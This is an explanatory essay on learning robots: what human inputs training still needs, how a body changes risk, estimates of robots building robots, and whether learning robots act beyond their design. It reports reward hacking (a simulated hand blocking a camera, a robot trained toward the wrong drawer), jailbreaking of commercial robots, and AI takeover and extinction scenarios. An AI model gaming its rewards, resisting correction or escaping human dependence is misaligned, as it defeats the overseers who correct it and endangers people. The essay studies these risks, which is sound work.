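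In the example of the shirt with the upward-facing collar, the robot's behaviour changed because people adopted a stricter definition of a folded shirt and labelled its attempts accordingly. Labels define the task as well as measure how well the robot does it, so anyone who replaces human labels with a model's judgement hands part of that definition to the model. Ghasemipour and colleagues limited this by using a frozen copy of the model to calculate rewards, which kept the standard the same while the policy changed. If the judging model had kept learning along with the policy, the standard could have shifted without anyone choosing a new one.

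AutoRT comes closer to goal-setting, since no person told the robots to move any particular sponge. However, the robots were carrying out a broader instruction to collect varied data within the rules. The researchers could steer the tasks by editing the prompt, which could also include a direct human command. As with Voyager, the Minecraft agent, the software chose tasks to serve a purpose that people had set.

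Researchers studying intrinsic motivation try to train robots without a stated task. They reward a robot for something about its own learning, such as encountering unfamiliar situations or making better predictions, rather than for a task like packing a box. In one simple version, the robot predicts its next camera image and receives a reward equal to the prediction error. This reward would give the robot a reason to poke an unfamiliar toy without being told to, and to leave it for something else once it could predict how the toy moved.

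A robot like this would generate its own short-term targets, which the block-pushing arms did not do. But its engineers would still have chosen to reward curiosity, and could replace that reward. A robot that seeks prediction errors could also end up doing something useless, such as watching television continuously because it can't predict how the pictures will change. None of the four systems above that improve through practice uses this kind of reward. The AutoRT researchers measured how varied the system's data was, but they used that figure for evaluation and did not train the robots to increase it.

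### What people still supply

The table below lists who or what supplied each input while the robots practised or collected data. The demonstrations column instead covers the training before that stage.

| System | Task | First demonstrations | Corrective actions | Success labels | Resets | Approval of each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | People | People | People, except in the shirt-folding tests | People | People | Engineers run each round of retraining |
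| *Learning While Deploying* | People | People | People | Required for every attempt | Not automated | None: the fleet receives updates automatically |
| Collective Experience Learning | People | People | None | People | People | None: the fleet receives updates automatically |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues' block and banana robots | People set the type of task, and a program picks instructions | People | None | The model | People, but only occasionally | None: the policy updates automatically |
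| AutoRT | A language model, under rules that people wrote | People, or engineers' code for the picking program | People control some attempts throughout | Not used to guide the robots | People, but only occasionally | Not applicable: the policies stay frozen |

No system in the table removes every human input. Several do not need people to supply corrective actions or approve updates, one does not need human success labels, and AutoRT chooses individual tasks automatically. Two systems rarely need resets, but only because their tasks usually left the scene usable. All four systems that learned from practice began with human demonstrations. Rayyan and colleagues' bowl-fetching humanoid started without demonstrations, but it copied a controller that engineers had written by hand, so people had still worked out how to do the task.

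The table also omits safety monitoring. The operators of the 96 robots monitored safety all day, and AutoRT's supervisors watched robots driving through occupied offices. A fleet could stop needing people to teach it but still need them to monitor safety.

Nothing in the table rules out a developer combining the most independent entry from each column. A language model would propose tasks, the robots would judge their own attempts and learn from the fleet's successes, and new versions would go out automatically. But these parts may not work well together. Self-judgement has so far been tested mainly on tasks where progress is easy to see, such as pushing an object across a tabletop, while Collective Experience Learning needs accurate labels on much more complicated tasks.

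Labeling also becomes harder to automate as a robot improves. Suppose an automatic judge correctly labels 95% of successes and 95% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 600 of 1,000 attempts, the judge will label 410 attempts as failures, 30 of them wrongly. If the robot succeeds in 980, the judge will label 68 as failures, 49 of them wrongly. A method that concentrates its training on failures would then train mostly on mislabeled successes. To replace human labelers at that stage, the judge would have to make far fewer mistakes than the robot.

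Resetting the scene after each attempt could be the harder problem. A robot that packs phones could also learn to unpack them, and Amin and colleagues suggest that a high-level model could plan how to restore the scene. That might work for a phone box, but it won't work for espresso, which uses up coffee on every attempt, or for a dropped glass, because a person has to replace both.

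## What a body adds and what it limits

A body makes an AI system's mistakes more serious, but it also makes the system depend on the people who supply and repair its hardware. Some researchers have argued that an AI system needs a body to become intelligent.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

In the 1980s, many AI researchers built robots that turned sensor data into an internal description of the world, reasoned about it, and then acted. Brooks rejected this design in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). He built robots from simple parts that ran at the same time, each connecting perception directly to action. For example, one part might turn a robot away from obstacles while another drove it towards open space. His companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason*, describes situatedness and embodiment as the two cornerstones of the approach. Roughly, the robot deals with its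 actual surroundings instead of an abstract description, and does so through a body.

Brooks reported that his robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Robots could therefore carry out tasks on their own decades ago, without anything like the general knowledge of a current AI model.

Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed that researchers also study agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments would take less money, effort and expertise.

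Later evidence favours Etzioni on reasoning and planning. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that language models trained mostly on text and images now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. HomeBody's general-purpose model directed a humanoid around an unfamiliar kitchen. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

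The evidence is weaker for movement. HomeBody's model relied on ready-made skills, and FetchMan's policy needed practice at picking up bowls, though only in simulation. A defender of Brooks could add that text and images come from people, who learned about the world through their own bodies. Even if that is true, an AI system can still acquire much of this knowledge second-hand.

Connecting a model to a robot changes what the model can affect, but people still set the task.

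### What a body adds

A surgeon who gets bad advice from a language model has a chance to notice the error before cutting, but that chance is lost when a robot surgeon acts on the same error itself. Perlo and colleagues describe a highly autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake, and a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't work out what will happen next. Removing an organ can't be fully undone, unlike an error in text, which a person can delete.

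Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. This doesn't prove that the AI caused the injuries, since a company may also speed up its production line when it installs robots. They also cite experiments in which researchers bypassed the safety training of commercial robots, a technique called jailbreaking. Jailbreaking makes a chatbot produce forbidden text, but it could make a robot deliberately collide with someone.

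Robots also encounter situations that no test covered. Suppose a kitchen varies in only 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether the floor is wet, a drawer is open or a child is present. That gives more than a million combinations, and testing each one for two minutes would take one robot four years. Most of the combinations won't matter, but engineers can't be sure which ones will. Software encounters unfamiliar situations too, but its developers can run thousands of tests at once and restart after each failure.

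A third danger comes from running the same policy on many robots. If 100 robots each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, and five or more fail on the same day only about once in 300 days. If all the failures instead come from one shared fault that is triggered on 1% of days, each robot fails just as often, but all 100 fail together. A single supervisor could handle the independent failures but not 100 at once.

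Robots from different manufacturers can also share faults. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that many systems use the same few ready-made networks to process camera images, so a weakness in one network spreads to every system built on it. When a fleet receives updates every few minutes without human approval, a new fault can reach every robot before anyone has seen it cause trouble. The same update system lets a developer repair the whole fleet quickly, and sending each update to a few robots first could keep much of that benefit at lower risk.

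### Testing the model and testing the robot

A developer may test a model thoroughly before release without knowing that another company will use it to control a robot arm. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss this problem in a 2026 paper on AI governance (a different *Position* paper from the one on continual learning). They use "embodiment gain" to mean the improvement in capabilities from connecting a model to sensors and actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement.

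Embodiment gain is one of several "non-model gains", meaning improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. A model can also gain abilities from more computing time to work on a problem, better software tools or access to restricted data. These changes can all happen without altering the network's parameters, so tests the developer ran before release may miss the new ability.

A body also changes the risks of a model's errors. Suppose a language model mistakes bleach for vinegar in one photograph out of 500. In a chat window, this is a minor error that the user may spot. In a robot that cleans 50 bathrooms a day, it could mean mixing bleach with the wrong product every ten days. An error rate that the developer judged acceptable for chat is therefore not acceptable for the robot.

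A body can also reduce the danger, because a robot may be too weak or slow to carry out a dangerous plan. Testers therefore need to examine the whole system: the model, its skills, the body, the speed and force limits, and the place where the robot will work. Goemans and colleagues conclude that managing these risks requires cooperation between several companies in the supply chain. They list embodiment among problems that may emerge in coming years but don't measure how much a body adds. They also want wider checks to supplement tests of the model, since a fault in the model will matter in any body that uses it.

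### What a body limits

Robots gain experience more slowly in the physical world than in simulation. If each of Figure's 200,000 simulated environments ran in real time, an hour of balance training would produce 200,000 hours of experience. The 96 robots in the phone-packing study would need almost three months of continuous work to collect as much. This limits how fast a robot can learn a skill through physical trial and error, but the limit offers less protection when the skill transfers well from a simulator.

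Robot bodies also need recharging and repair. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two per charge and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He also gives the real example of Starship's pavement delivery robot, which already seemed to work well when he saw it at a university six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held it back more than any missing invention.

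A robot is easier to find and stop than a program that someone can copy to another computer. It occupies one place, people nearby can see what it is doing, and it stops when its battery is empty or somebody cuts the power. But stopping it isn't always safe. A humanoid that loses power while standing may fall on someone, and a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. Switching off one robot also doesn't stop the others that run the same policy, or the model itself if it runs in a data centre.

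### Keeping a robot running without people

A humanoid that can swap its own battery still needs people to keep charged batteries available and eventually make new ones. Even as the robot takes over each task, it still depends on people further up the supply chain.

Repair is harder than recharging. If a company had 1,000 humanoids that each broke down once a week and took eight hours to fix, it would need 200 full-time repairers. If the robots could do these repairs themselves, the work would take about 5% of the fleet's time, and the company could tolerate frequent breakdowns. Until robots can make the repairs, even rare breakdowns leave them dependent on people.

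Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues observe in *Robot Metabolism* (2024) that animals heal and grow, but most robots are single machines with little ability to do either. They published a possible alternative in *Science Advances* in 2025. They build robots from Truss Links, bar-shaped modules that can lengthen, shorten and connect magnetically. According to Columbia Engineering, where the project is based, these robots can grow and repair themselves using parts from their surroundings or from other robots.

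*Robots eating other robots* reports that Truss Link structures reconnected after their magnets came apart, and that one could replace a faulty link with a new one. This self-repair is limited because the robots can use only compatible modules that people have already made. Unlike an animal, which breaks down food for energy and materials, a Truss Link robot can't turn scrap metal into a motor, so it would stop growing once it ran out of spare links.

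Robots would also have to make the parts to do without people entirely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that could keep increasing their own population if every human died. They would have to run power plants and mines, turn quartz into silicon, make chips from it, and repair every machine involved. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years, and thinks there is a 10–20% chance it never happens.

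Cotra and Lee disagree largely about what limits humanoids. Cotra thinks current robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, so better AI models could make existing machines far more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, which have much less sense of touch than a person's. Both accept that manufacturers could scale up production of a good design fairly predictably, but Lee doubts that a cheap, durable robot with human abilities is close.

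They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all the employees of the world's chip factories vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of specialists know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on these jobs beforehand, because it would be profitable, and later systems to work out the rest by experiment. Her answer is more convincing for chip factories, where profits are high, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers they depend on. For those suppliers, her argument depends on general-purpose robots being able to learn almost any job.

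No factory comes close to this standard. Cotra notes that even in almost fully automated factories, people pick things up and put them down between machines. Lee expects many companies to keep this arrangement, because a simple, durable robot that does 90% of a job can be a better purchase than a humanoid that does all of it.

### How fast robots could build robots

If robots could do all the work of making robots, their numbers might grow very quickly. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) explore this possibility in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note they describe as rough, written for the research organisation Forethought. They expect growth to pass through three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras, and physical output rises about tenfold. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, extremely small machines take over from these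 robots, since small things can reproduce faster than large ones.

A network of factories would copy itself as a whole, with some machines making the parts for others, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed in two ways. US manufacturers produce about $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment, so they take about two years to produce value equal to those assets. Night shifts and better management by AI would cut the estimate to about a year. The second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiplied this fast would also have to build new factories, which raises the estimate to around a year. The note's main text suggests a final figure of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

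Growth would then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double. For example, suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the time keeps halving after every three. Thirty doublings, a roughly billionfold increase, would take about six years, compared with 30 years without any learning.

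Most of the "explosion" therefore comes from this learning effect, for which the evidence is poor. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they have no trustworthy data for robots and borrow figures from other industries. They then extend the trend from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, or more than 12,000 for every person alive. At the optimistic end of their range, the number of robots would double in less than a second, which suggests that the trend would not hold that far. They rely more on comparisons with fast-breeding animals, which suggest a minimum doubling time of days or weeks.

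Binder avoids the learning effect by assuming that technology stays the same. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these, he calculates how fast all the industries could expand together if robots did the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced.

| Estimate | Conditions | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Current physical technology, with abundant AI labour | About a year, or a few years |
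| Binder | Full automation, with all output reinvested | About a year |
| Binder | The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| Binder | Full automation, with half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | Full automation without fossil fuels | Closer to two years |
| Binder | Starting from today's economy once AI can do all human work | Several years for the first doubling |

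By comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, with people doing much of the work.

Binder's method answers some common objections. For example, mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive metals would barely slow growth. But one reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his more technical account, argued that advanced chips could become the bottleneck because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed and that companies could compensate for delays by building more at once, but he hadn't investigated the question in detail. The tables record only what a chip factory buys, so they can't show whether anyone, human or robot, has the unwritten knowledge to run a new one.

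Another reader asked who would buy all these products. Others replied that countries might keep expanding to win an arms race, which requires no consumers. Governments could also restrict the growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assesses nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Binder expects regulation to cause delays but thinks some country would eventually allow the robots because they would make it so much richer.

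The biggest uncertainty is whether and when AI will be able to do all the necessary work. These calculations estimate how fast an economy could grow after that point, and Binder accepts that current systems aren't close to it. His result makes rapid growth plausible if full automation arrives, but it isn't evidence that it will arrive soon.

An economy could also grow fast while still depending on people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since people could move over from the other 19 tasks. The remaining task would be only a minor obstacle to growth, but the economy would not be self-sufficient, because all of it would stop if people refused to do that task.

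### Whether a catastrophe needs robots

An AI system could do enormous damage without controlling a robot. It could attack computer networks that run hospitals or power stations, or it could pay, persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Many people already follow instructions from a computer, such as warehouse workers who fetch the items shown on a screen. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI systems direct human labour, also needs no advances in robotics.

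An AI able to kill everyone on Earth might not survive doing so. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an advanced AI that suddenly did this would probably doom itself too, because it needs electricity and people run the power plants. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI would first need robots and factories on a scale comparable to the whole world economy, which would be difficult to hide. Cotra also thinks AI systems would likely need to be self-sufficient to cause complete human extinction.

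This dependence protects people only from a system that wants to survive and understands what it needs. A system pursuing a short-term goal might destroy the power grid anyway, and so might one that misjudged how long it could last. A person who used AI to cause a disaster might not care whether the AI survived. The argument is also weaker if robots aren't the only route to self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks a highly intelligent system might direct people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce by themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

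An AI that needed people could also keep them alive and working. Cotra describes an intermediate stage in which an AI population depends on unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do as it directs. She suggests that a thousand or a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across the world's mines, forests and telephone poles. If Lee is right, people could bring such a system down by refusing to work, whereas on Cotra's estimate it would only have to control a workforce the size of a small town.

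## The argument that learning robots will act beyond their design

A robot that depends on people for power and repairs can still do things its designers never intended. People use "beyond their design" to mean at least five things. Whether we should expect more of this behavior as robots learn, and how much it matters, depends partly on which meaning is used.

### Five meanings of "beyond their design"

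Developers hope robots will succeed in situations outside their training. Perlo and colleagues mention robots that unpacked groceries with little prior context. Such a robot goes beyond its training but still does the job its designers intended.

Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, means obtaining a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp objects. People watching from a single camera angle judged whether it was holding them. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have grasped it, and the judges rewarded it for this.

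In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are correct but the robot learns the wrong goal, because the right and wrong goals coincide throughout training. Suppose engineers reward a robot only when it puts the red cup in the sink, and the red cup always stands on the left. The robot could learn to put whatever is on the left in the sink and still collect every reward, and nobody would notice the error until someone swapped the cups.

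Continued learning can also change a robot gradually. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to improve its performance. The robot may have behaved exactly as described when it left the factory, but it later learns that galloping makes the battery last longer, and one day it runs into a small child and injures him.

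Finally, a robot might adopt new goals that neither its rewards nor its instructions called for. The imagined laundry robot that starts tidying bookshelves is an example.

| Meaning | Example | Real or hypothetical | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in an untrained situation | Robots unpack groceries with little prior context | Real | Nothing needs correcting |
| Specification gaming | A robot hand blocks the camera's view and appears to grasp an object | Real, in simulation | A better reward |
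| Goal misgeneralisation | A robot takes the cup on the left instead of the red one | Hypothetical | More varied training |
| Gradual change through continued learning | A robot dog starts to gallop indoors | Hypothetical | Retesting, or freezing the parameters |
| Adoption of new ends | A laundry robot takes up tidying bookshelves | Hypothetical | Unclear without knowing the cause |

Evidence for one of these is rarely evidence for another. A robot's ability to handle unfamiliar groceries shows that it generalises well but gives us no reason to think it will start choosing its own goals.

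### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued, against popular belief, that a machine can produce things people haven't put into it and need not remain under human control. His main example was a checkers program developed at IBM. It reviewed the games it had played and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

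Wiener gave two reasons why this could be dangerous. People may give a machine a purpose that only resembles what they want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, for example, could bankrupt its owner by filling warehouses with bottles nobody will buy. People may also be too slow to intervene. A machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He compared this to a patient with healthy muscles who can't stand up because he can't feel where his legs are.

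Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In the passage quoted by Today in Science History, he argued that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it produces only what someone has put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those under the programmer's rules.

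Samuel's program supports his view about goals. It found better moves than he did, but its goal was always to win at checkers. His reply is weaker on control, because knowing where a behaviour comes from doesn't make it predictable. Christiano's team supplied the robot hand's training method and the human judges, but the hand still learned to block the camera, which they didn't want. In Samuel's terms, this behaviour was a subsidiary intention derived from the reward. If subsidiary intentions can go wrong like this, a machine can cause trouble without a will of its own.

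The two men never settled their disagreement. Writing after Wiener's death, Samuel still called Wiener's concern about automation an "obsession". Wiener had gone further in a 1949 essay quoted by Vice, calling every degree of independence given to a learning machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". This treats all independence alike, but a vacuum cleaner that learns a quicker way back to its charger becomes slightly more independent without becoming any better able to defy its owner.

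### The argument in full

Modern versions of Wiener's warning combine several claims, and it is possible to accept some and reject others:

1. Learning changes a robot's behaviour after its last test.
2. The reward only approximates what the designers want.
3. The world presents cases that nobody foresaw.

So some of the robot's behaviour will be unforeseen.

4. Some of this behaviour will pursue ends that nobody set, or resist correction.
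5. Supervision will not catch it in time.

So serious harm is possible.

### Change after the last test

Premise 1 is true of only some robots. The fleet in *Learning While Deploying* received new policies automatically, so its behaviour could change many times in an afternoon. Most robots in service run frozen policies, and a developer can make premise 1 false of a robot by keeping its policy frozen.

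A robot's memory can still change after its parameters are frozen. In another of Matthias's hypothetical examples, a Mars vehicle records how hard each stretch of ground was to cross and uses these records to choose later routes. If it drives into a hole, its choice of route may have depended on records it collected after landing.

Freezing a system after training also prevents it from adapting to new conditions. Matthias describes a lift system in a 90-storey office tower that learns where to leave its idle lifts. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to keep some waiting there, and afterwards it should learn to stop. A frozen system would serve the building worse. Matthias argues more generally that reinforcement learning in service removes the distinction between training and use. Because the system learns by trial and error, some errors during use are part of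 how it works.

A developer who wants the benefits of learning could instead retest each version before releasing it. The last test would then come after the latest change, so premise 1 would no longer apply. This is difficult partly because testing takes time. A test of 120 two-minute trials would occupy one robot for four hours, as long as the fleet's whole practice session in *Learning While Deploying*. The fleet's 16 robots could share the trials and finish in 15 minutes, but they would have to stop practising each time. In practice, a developer would have to release fewer, larger updates.

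Retesting also works only if the test measures the right thing, which is harder than it sounds.

### Rewards that only approximate the goal

Many anecdotes support Premise 2. Dharna and colleagues present 26 of them, most of which the researchers involved recounted firsthand. Their paper is a sequel to a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues about evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by varying them and keeping the best. In one example from that collection, a six-legged robot flipped upside down to move quickly without its feet touching the ground.

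A simulated humanoid later did something similar. The researchers wanted to find as many ways of walking as possible, classified by how much of the time each foot was on the ground. They assumed that zero contact was impossible. They also removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot's body drops too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor.

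These stories show that specification gaming can happen, but not how often, because people collect surprising results and forget ordinary ones. Many also come from games or simulators, where a trick may depend on unrealistic physics. In one case, an agent learning to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it found movements that made the monsters' fireballs fade away, which the real game doesn't allow. A robot that relied on such a trick would probably just fail when engineers first tried it on real hardware.

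Recent work on robot rewards gives more systematic evidence. Developers increasingly use vision-language models to judge a robot's attempts from camera images, because human labels are expensive. *RoboReward* (2026) tested a range of these models on real robot tasks and found none that did well on every task. A real robot learned better with the paper's own reward model than with one of Google's, but not as well as with rewards from people. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports the more basic fault that rewording the instruction can change the reward for exactly the same movements.

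The best measured example involves a chest of drawers. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a model that looks at eight images from an attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. For comparison, they repeated the training with a perfectly accurate reward, the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with no further training:

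| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. Robometer's reward improved the robot's success rate but nearly tripled the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer. The difference from the accurate reward was 14.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 25), so its size is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The arm wasn't learning during these trials, so freezing the policy would have kept the fault in place, and frozen parameters alone are not enough to prevent such errors.

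### Why training favoured the wrong drawer

In simulation, Robometer scored the original policy's wrong-drawer failures almost as high as its successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because the robot achieved very little in most of them. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored far better than what the robot usually did.

A formula makes this precise. Suppose training raises the reward as far as it can while paying a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The best policy under that trade-off changes how often each kind of attempt occurs:

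new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β allows a bigger change. The original policy succeeded in 17% of its simulated attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14% and failed in some other way in 69%. Those other failures must have averaged a score of about 0.18. If every attempt scored the average for its kind and β were set to 0.5 for illustration, successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, while other failures would fall to 47%. In the actual simulated training, successes rose to about 27% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%.

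With weak training, a behaviour becomes more common whenever it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it scores no higher than the behaviour the designers want.

This explains why two common safeguards missed the problem. Developers usually check that the reward model can tell success from failure and that the robot succeeds more often after training. Robometer passed the first check because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance, but most failures were easier to recognize, so the overall figure stayed high. The robot passed the second check because its success rate rose.

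Engineers can use the same formula to check for problems before training, since it needs only scores from the untrained policy. Luo and colleagues applied it to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and it correctly indicated in all nine whether the reward would increase wrong-object errors. They made seven of those predictions before training. They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, a program returns every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, produces new images and has Robometer score them. The robot then gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

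Premise 2 is therefore well supported, but it doesn't follow that reward errors are unpredictable. Luo and colleagues could predict this one because they knew which mistake to count. They tested only two tasks, and a robot in a kitchen could make many more mistakes than anyone would think to list.

### What a retest would have to catch

The policy that opened the wrong drawer most often would have passed a retest that recorded only success. A retest has to count different kinds of failure separately and be long enough to tell them apart.

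If a developer runs a 20-trial test on each new version, a policy that opens the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time would do so three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests. The original policy, which opens the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, would do so three times or more almost as often. Three wrong drawers would therefore be weak evidence about whether a new version is worse than the original.

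Automatic judges could make longer tests practical, but a failure detector that works on a frozen policy becomes less reliable once a policy trains against it, according to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies. Little robotics research has examined how far training can go before a robot's score stops tracking its real performance. The survey suggests scoring each version of a policy twice, first with the judge used in training and then with a panel of other judges. A policy that has only learned to score well with its training judge should pass the first test and fail the second.

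A panel of judges would work only if the judges had different weaknesses. When Luo and colleagues replaced Robometer with a model from *RoboReward*, the new model gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. A panel of those two models would have approved the wrong drawer. At least one check should use something else, such as a sensor on the drawer or a person watching a sample of the videos.

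### Situations nobody foresaw

Few people dispute premise 3. The power cut that stopped Waymo's cars and the stairs that Butter-Bench's robot went down are two examples. Perlo and colleagues add a hypothetical case in which a swarm of robots gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself.

Engineers can reduce the risk by giving robots narrow tasks, which is the usual objection to this argument. A robot that packs one model of phone inside a fenced cell will meet far fewer surprises than one that tidies family homes, and that is a good reason to trust it more. But a narrow task doesn't guarantee a sound reward. The drawer robot had one instruction and one piece of furniture, and it still learned to open the wrong drawer. Narrowing the task mainly limits the damage from such mistakes. Opening the wrong drawer in a laboratory is harmless, but a robot that fetches medicine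 could bring somebody the wrong pills.

The objection also has less force as companies pursue general-purpose robots, which are valuable because nobody has to list their tasks beforehand.

Given premises 2 and 3, the first conclusion follows even for a robot that learns nothing after training. Training can leave it with a slightly wrong rule, and it may eventually enter a situation where the error matters. Continued learning adds more opportunities for this to happen.

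### The responsibility gap

If nobody could have foreseen what a robot did, it may be unclear who should answer for it. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they know about and control. Normally, a manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. This arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules, because the manufacturer can't predict its behavior and the operator doesn't direct it.

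Suppose one of Matthias's learning lifts leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's method minimises waiting on average. Nobody chose to leave her there or could have known it would happen. Matthias thought society had to accept such gaps in responsibility or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

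Matthias moves too quickly from not predicting a particular event to not being responsible for it. A company that sells a robot dog that experiments with its gait can foresee that it might knock over a child, even if no one there thought it might gallop. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced AI developers expect reward functions to have loopholes. A developer who expects loopholes can't fairly claim to be surprised when a robot finds one. Matthias himself accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without properly warning about its dangers.

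He also mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although the law can separate them by making a manufacturer pay for damage without proof that anyone was to blame. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) considers both, starting from the same limits on predicting what a learning robot will do. Even when no learning is involved, it is hard to say who is responsible when many people and technical components share a task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains.

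Learning across a fleet widens one version of the gap. A robot may injure someone because of a habit its shared policy learned in other people's homes. Its owner didn't teach it that habit and couldn't have foreseen it. The developer, however, holds the training data and sends out the updates, so it has the best chance of finding the cause and preventing a repeat. That is a reason to hold the developer responsible, even when it couldn't have predicted the particular injury.

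### Ends that nobody set

Premise 4 makes a much stronger claim than that robots will surprise us. In a weak sense, a robot already pursues an end nobody set whenever it has learned the wrong rule. Luo and colleagues' second task comes close to showing this. A robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore another cube of nearly the same colour. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube was in the second position. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%.

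When the correct cube was in the second position, training eliminated the wrong stacks and raised success above 80%. A test using only that layout would have suggested that the robot had learned which cube to stack, but a preference for the second position would produce the same result. This shows how a robot can pass a test by learning something other than what was intended, though Luo and colleagues don't describe it as goal misgeneralisation or claim that the robot has goals in any rich sense.

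The stronger claim is that robots will adopt new goals of their own. None of the robots that improved through practice in recent experiments did so, which fits Samuel's account.

Behaviour that looks like a new interest can also have an ordinary explanation. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Pokémon Red with a reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. It left the first room, then lingered in a part of town with moving water, animated flowers and people walking about. The animations kept producing slightly new images, and each one earned a reward, but an observer might have thought that the agent had lost interest in the game and started to enjoy the view. The programmer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went back to exploring.

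Wiener had a more general reason to expect trouble. He compared an intelligent machine to an enslaved person whose owner wants both cleverness and obedience, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". The comparison assumes that a machine would have wishes of its own, as an enslaved person does before anyone gives them an order, but that is the point in dispute. Totschnig argues that an advanced AI might revise its final goal, which is one way a machine could come to have such wishes, but his argument isn't evidence about current robots.

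### Resistance to correction

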